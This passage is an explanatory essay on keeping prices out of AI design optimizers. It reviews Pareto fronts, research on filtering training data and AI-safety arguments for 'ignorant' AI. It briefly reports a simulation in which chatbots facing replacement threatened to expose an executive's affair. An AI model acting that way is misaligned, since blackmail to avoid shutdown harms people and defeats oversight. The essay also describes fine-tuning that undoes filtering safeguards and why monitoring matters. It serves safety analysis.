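| Several quantities, left as a Pareto front | A list of the quantities that matter | No ratios, unless it also sees which designs people pick |
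| Several quantities with weights | One ratio fewer than the number of quantities | Relative prices at one date, if the weights came from prices |
| Full prices | A price for every input | All the ratios and their level in money |

Leaving the objectives as a front keeps the ratios out of the optimizer but takes more work. The usual way to find a front is to solve the problem for many sets of weights. With four quantities and ten values for each of the three ratios, that takes 1,000 runs instead of one. Choosing a design from the front then requires explicit preferences among the objectives, as Michalek, Feinberg and Papalambros (2004) point out.

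Software that helps with the choice can learn the missing ratios. Reverdy and colleagues built a system that has a designer pick the better of two sets of results, repeats this with other pairs, and fits a value function to the answers. Placing a new design among 64 that the designer has already ranked takes about six comparisons. The system found the preferred design in tests, but only with a simulated designer. A company that wanted to keep relative prices out of its optimizer would also have to keep these answers out of the optimizer's training data.

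Full prices can add much more economic knowledge than ratios, depending on the data recorded with them. If a parts list gives a supplier, a date and an order size with each of its 200 prices, a system could learn who sells what, how discounts grow with quantity and which prices rise together. Nobody could work out any of that from the figure of 1.87 that the wing designers needed.

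## The case for and against withholding prices from AI design systems

Some AI safety researchers would see an advantage in a design system that is never given prices or any other information about how people trade. The argument comes from the broader idea of building AI that knows a lot about science and engineering and very little about people.

### AI without models of people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the idea in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which is about artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most kinds of thinking. They defined a "human model" as any part of such a system that imitates people or predicts what they want or approve of. Most safety research relied on human models, because a system has to learn what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more practical work on systems without human models.

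Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern was how to check a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and the reviewers like the result. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a plan that looks good probably is good, but if it also knows what reviewers like, the plan may look good for that reason alone. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past tests instead of the subject.

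An optimizer that minimises estimated cost tends to choose designs whose cost has been underestimated. Suppose it compares 1,000 designs that would all really cost $100, using estimates with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $10. The design with the lowest estimate will appear to cost about $68, because the search selects the largest underestimate. Minimising mass instead does not favour underestimated designs, as long as the errors are unrelated to mass, so the cost estimate for the chosen design would be about right on average. Engineers can then use that estimate as an independent check.

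Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs, with the toy example of an objective whose sign is reversed. A mass optimizer with this bug would design an absurdly heavy bracket, which anyone would reject, but a purchasing system with the same bug and access to the company's account might spend as much as it could.

STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect the model's internal workings to make sure it wasn't representing anything else. The author warned that a very capable STEM AI might still develop aims that conflict with people's, and might build other models that do represent the outside world. It could also speed up the development of powerful technology without helping anyone make other AI systems safe.

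The main reply to these proposals has been that people can't closely supervise how a system reasons without teaching it about people, and that supervising it may add more safety than keeping it ignorant of them.

Other writers would withhold different subjects. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving out research on machine learning and AI safety, so that a model knows less about how it works and how people might catch it misbehaving. The proposal closest to economics comes from the law professor Martin Skladany, who argues in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* that lawmakers should ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, including research on how people react to losses or to the first price they see. His ban would still allow a model to learn prices, such as the price of steel.

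LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes nearly the opposite approach, in which developers keep what people have written but store most of it as a record of who said what, and when. They store measurements and proven results separately, as facts. A supplier's quote would stay in the data as that supplier's claim.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to withhold prices in particular. The argument here is therefore a reconstruction, which combines the general case for ignorant AI with engineers' existing habit of designing by mass, energy or area. It has five premises:

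1. Physical objectives lead to designs that are good enough to use.
2. A system trained on physical objectives stays ignorant of economies.
3. That ignorance removes something a harmful system would need.
4. People can add prices afterwards.
5. Developers will accept the loss.

### Whether the designs are good enough

The measured cost penalties of designing with physical quantities instead of prices are under 2% for some airliners and bridges, 51% for a rocket designed for the smallest velocity change, and over 300% for a small chip project on the newest process. The small penalties mostly come from problems that people had already narrowed down. For example, the bridge optimizer only traded concrete against steel within one type of bridge. A city that needs to get 5,000 people an hour across a river could consider a bridge, a tunnel or a ferry, and the lightest of these could easily be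 the wrong choice.

A defender of withholding prices can reply that engineers always write the requirements, and that an optimizer doesn't need to know why a limit is there. Kumar and Garrabrant expected writing requirements to be difficult in general, because without human models people have to turn each useful task into an exact specification, and exact specifications usually leave out something people care about.

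Engineering is probably one of the easier fields in which to replace prices with physical quantities, because companies already specify loads, stiffness and working life in numbers. It is harder for products that touch people. For example, an optimizer that minimises the mass of a chair needs limits that keep the chair comfortable, and those limits come from studies of human bodies. The first premise is therefore reasonable for components with clear requirements, provided that someone who understands costs has already chosen what kind of thing to build.

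### Leaving a topic out of training data

Developers can make a system ignorant of economies either by training a small system on physical data alone or by training a general language model on ordinary text with the economics removed. Several experiments since 2025 have tested the second method on other subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters that were meant to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. In the accompanying EleutherAI blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, they reason that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses a request.

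Researchers built a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and removed every training document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the main training collection. In one version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put back the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

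The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the removed knowledge. They did about as well as a model trained on everything when tested on general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the removed subject by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood it for up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

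A later paper, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using 1/30 of the computation. The word-level filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the subject nearest to medicine, but not of other sciences or the humanities.

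Filtering doesn't stop a model from learning the subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. They then added one reverse training step after every 50 ordinary ones, to make the model worse at some of the removed documents. Catching up now took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many but still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

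These methods would suit prices much less well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) studied topics such as virology and nuclear physics, each with about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Prices, by contrast, appear in many kinds of text, including news reports, novels, shop pages, court judgments and engineering handbooks.

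Suppose a fifth of a 500-billion-token collection mentions prices, and a filter removes 98% of that text. The remaining 2% is 2 billion tokens, 50 times as much text as Roland and colleagues had for each of their topics. Small amounts of missed text matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on stories in English and Spanish and found that filtering out the Spanish was much less effective when the filter missed even a few Spanish stories.

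A stricter filter catches more but also removes more useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the program that O'Brien and colleagues used to recognise hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering out medicine harmed the neighbouring subject of biology, and filtering out prices would harm engineering itself, since much of what engineers write about materials and manufacturing explains which choice is cheaper and why. Deleting only the figures would leave price information in sentences such as "titanium is too expensive for most cars".

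Prices would also be unusually easy to teach back to a model. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't much computing, and they expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good data on a dangerous subject, whereas anyone can get price data from a supermarket's website. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, so a model that has never seen a price could probably still read a price list.

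That last result is useful to a company that wants to control what information its system has. The company could supply the few prices a job needs, and the system wouldn't keep them afterwards unless someone trained it on them. The result also means a system with internet access can look up what its developers left out.

Nobody has tested filtering on the largest models. The benefit has grown with model size so far, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse in models that can learn a subject from a handful of examples the filter missed. A model trained on a lot of physics could also infer some economics. For example, it could use the energy needed to refine each metal to guess that titanium costs more than steel.

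Training a small system on physical data avoids most of these problems. The chip-placement system EGGPlacer, for example, learned from artificial circuits, which contain no prices. A system trained on real designs could pick up some relative prices from past designers' choices, but it would learn little else about the economy. The second premise is therefore believable for narrow optimizers but hard to believe for general models.

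### What a harmful system would lose

Knowing prices could help a system with aims of its own obtain computers, materials or human help, since people sell all of these. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about psychology, since a system can hide things or manipulate people much more easily if it can predict what they will overlook.

Skladany describes a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which chatbots with access to an executive's emails learned that they were about to be replaced and often threatened to reveal the executive's affair. Filtering the training data could not have hidden the affair, because it was in the emails. But the chatbots had already learned in training that people fear such exposure, and a system without that knowledge might have found nothing useful in the emails.

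A price list contains very little knowledge of this kind. It includes the cost of a kilogram of aluminium, but not how to open an account, which orders need a second signature, or which suppliers don't check who is buying. A system could know every price and be unable to buy anything, or buy things without knowing any prices by accepting whatever the seller asks.

Withholding knowledge of contracts, payments, companies and hiring would therefore remove much more than withholding prices would. But this knowledge is even more widespread in ordinary text, so withholding it would strengthen the third premise and weaken the second.

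Physical knowledge can also do harm without economic knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Such a model learns nothing about people or prices, but it could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for about $80 at most, so someone with the right data can undo the safeguard even in a specialised model.

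In that example, a person supplies the bad intention and the money, and the model supplies the biological knowledge. Withholding economic knowledge from the model does nothing to prevent such misuse. It could only limit what a system does on its own initiative, and a program that returns a list of dimensions can do little on its own. The protection would matter most for a system that can act, such as an agent that orders prototypes from suppliers, but that agent needs to know about prices and suppliers to do its job.

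Ignorance could still be one useful safeguard among several. A system that has to look up how payments work leaves a record of its searches. Rathi and Radford expect a similar benefit from filtering in general, because a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives monitoring software more to detect. This is a good reason to keep irrelevant economic data out of a design system, but it supports a much weaker claim than the third premise.

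### Choosing from a Pareto front after the search

Under the fourth premise, the optimizer returns a Pareto front, and someone with a price list then picks a design from it.

For the three brackets, the optimizer would treat kilograms of titanium, aluminium and steel as separate quantities. Each bracket uses none of the other two metals, so all three are on the front. A buyer can add the purchase price and carrying cost of each and pick the cheapest. If a titanium smelter closes, the buyer can repeat the calculation with the new price without rerunning the optimizer. An optimizer that minimised only total mass would have returned the titanium bracket alone, so the buyer could not have used prices to choose among the three.

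The front always includes a cheapest design if every quantity has a fixed price above zero. For any design off the front, some other design uses no more of anything and less of something, so it costs less. With discounts for large orders, the cheapest design can be off the front. If 900 bolts cost $1.00 each and 1,000 cost $0.85 each, a design with 1,000 bolts costs $50 less than an otherwise identical one with 900, but it isn't on the front because it uses more bolts.

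The front also gets longer as the number of quantities grows. Suppose there are n designs whose scores on k quantities are unrelated to one another. Rank the designs from best to worst on the first quantity. The design in place i is on the front if none of the designs ranked above it is better on all the other quantities. The average number of designs on the front is then

N(n, k) = Σ N(i, k − 1) / i, with i running from 1 to n

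where N(n, 1) = 1, since only one design can be the best on a single quantity. For 1,000 designs, the formula gives these averages:

| Quantities | Designs on the front |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 8 | 537 |
| 10 | 765 |

With ten quantities, the search rules out fewer than a quarter of the designs, but real quantities are usually related. Mass and fuel use often rise together, which leaves fewer designs on the Pareto front. Adding insulation to a refrigerator increases its mass but reduces its electricity use, which leaves more.

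765 designs are too many to compare by eye, but a buyer with ten prices can find the cheapest with a spreadsheet. Finding the Pareto front is harder. Trying ten values for each ratio takes 1,000 runs with four quantities and a billion with ten. Better search methods need far fewer runs, but the space they have to cover still grows with every added quantity.

Engineers could avoid most of this work by searching only near current prices, but then they would have to tell the optimizer roughly what those prices are. They could also keep the prices in a separate program, as ChipletPart does, and give the optimizer only each design's total cost. But if that total is a fixed charge plus the sum of each quantity times its price, 11 sufficiently different designs and their totals are enough to work out ten prices and the fixed charge, so a system that learns from the totals can learn the prices too.

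The number of quantities a design system must report depends on how many inputs have separate prices. The designers of the box-wing airliner needed only wing weight and fuel, because they had settled almost everything else. A complete aircraft uses many alloys, machining processes and types of labour. Engineers can group these into a few totals, but each total combines inputs with different prices, just as total mass combines titanium and steel. Adding prices afterwards works well when a few quantities account for most of the differences in cost. Otherwise, the person who decides which quantities to report needs to know a lot about prices before the search begins.

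### Whether developers will accept the loss

Developers already leave some subjects out of training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has hinted at filtering the data for two of its models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could afford this work but keep their training methods secret. Public research on filtering is rare because it is slow and expensive.

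A general model without economics would be worth much less to the many customers who want help with budgets, quotes and purchasing, and its developer would have paid extra to make it that way. A company loses little by leaving out biological weapons, because few customers need help with them.

Even small penalties can matter to the companies that use the designs. Minimising energy instead of cost added 1.8% to the cost of the 30-metre bridge. A contractor that normally keeps 4% of its price as profit would lose more than two-fifths of that profit if it absorbed the increase. It could avoid the loss by choosing a design from a front afterwards, but would then pay for extra runs and someone's time.

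Some people would object to the filtering itself. *Position* (2026) argues that tools for removing unwanted knowledge before training also serve governments that want to suppress information. Skladany cites China's internet censorship as evidence that a subject can be removed on a large scale. Both could be right, and a filter for economic knowledge would be especially worrying because it would cover wages, taxes and the cost of food.

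Chip researchers have begun designing with general-purpose models, which have learned a good deal about prices in training. Narrow systems are still useful, mainly because they are cheap and fast. EGGPlacer lost nothing by leaving out economics, because placement comes after the decisions that commit the most money.

Other researchers are building large models from scientific data. The Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) describes Polymathic AI, a project to train such models across several sciences because its members think language models aren't grounded in physical reality. Its leader, Shirley Ho (2026), writes that a truly general scientific model does not exist yet. If one did, engineers might have a capable assistant trained on very little data about money. The project's aim is better science, though, so its developers have no particular reason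 to exclude economic data.

Roland and colleagues tested a method that could let one training run produce both a model with knowledge of economics for the purchasing department and one without it for the design team. They added small modules to a language model and trained each one mainly on a single sensitive topic. Switching a module off removed most of the model's knowledge of that topic, about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data would have. But each module held only a small share of the model's parameters, and economics might be too large and too mixed up with other subjects to fit in one.

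### A narrow optimizer or a general model without a price list

A company that wants to withhold prices today has two practical options. It can use a narrow optimizer built from physical data, or use a general model without giving it any prices.

| | Narrow optimizer | General model without a price list |
|---|---|---|
| Prices it knows at the start | None, apart from ratios implied by past designs | Rough prices from its training data |
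| Response to a vague request | Needs a written objective and limits first | Can ask questions and suggest limits |
| Response to a price list | Can't use one unless someone builds in an input for it | Can read it straight away |
| What it can do besides design | Usually nothing | Can contact suppliers or place orders if it has the tools |

A general model without a price list would still have learned in training that titanium costs more than steel, but its estimates would not reflect a smelter closure last week. Withholding the list therefore removes accurate prices but little of what the model has learned about prices. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and the same seems true of prices. A general model used for design should have current prices, because an engineer can correct a wrong price in a list far more easily than a wrong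 guess from the model's training.

The two kinds of system can also work together. A general model can turn a customer's request into an objective and limits, and a narrow optimizer can search for the design. The optimizer then has no price information, but the general model that sets its objective does. The company's protection depends on the general model's permissions, such as whether it can spend money or send messages without a person's approval.
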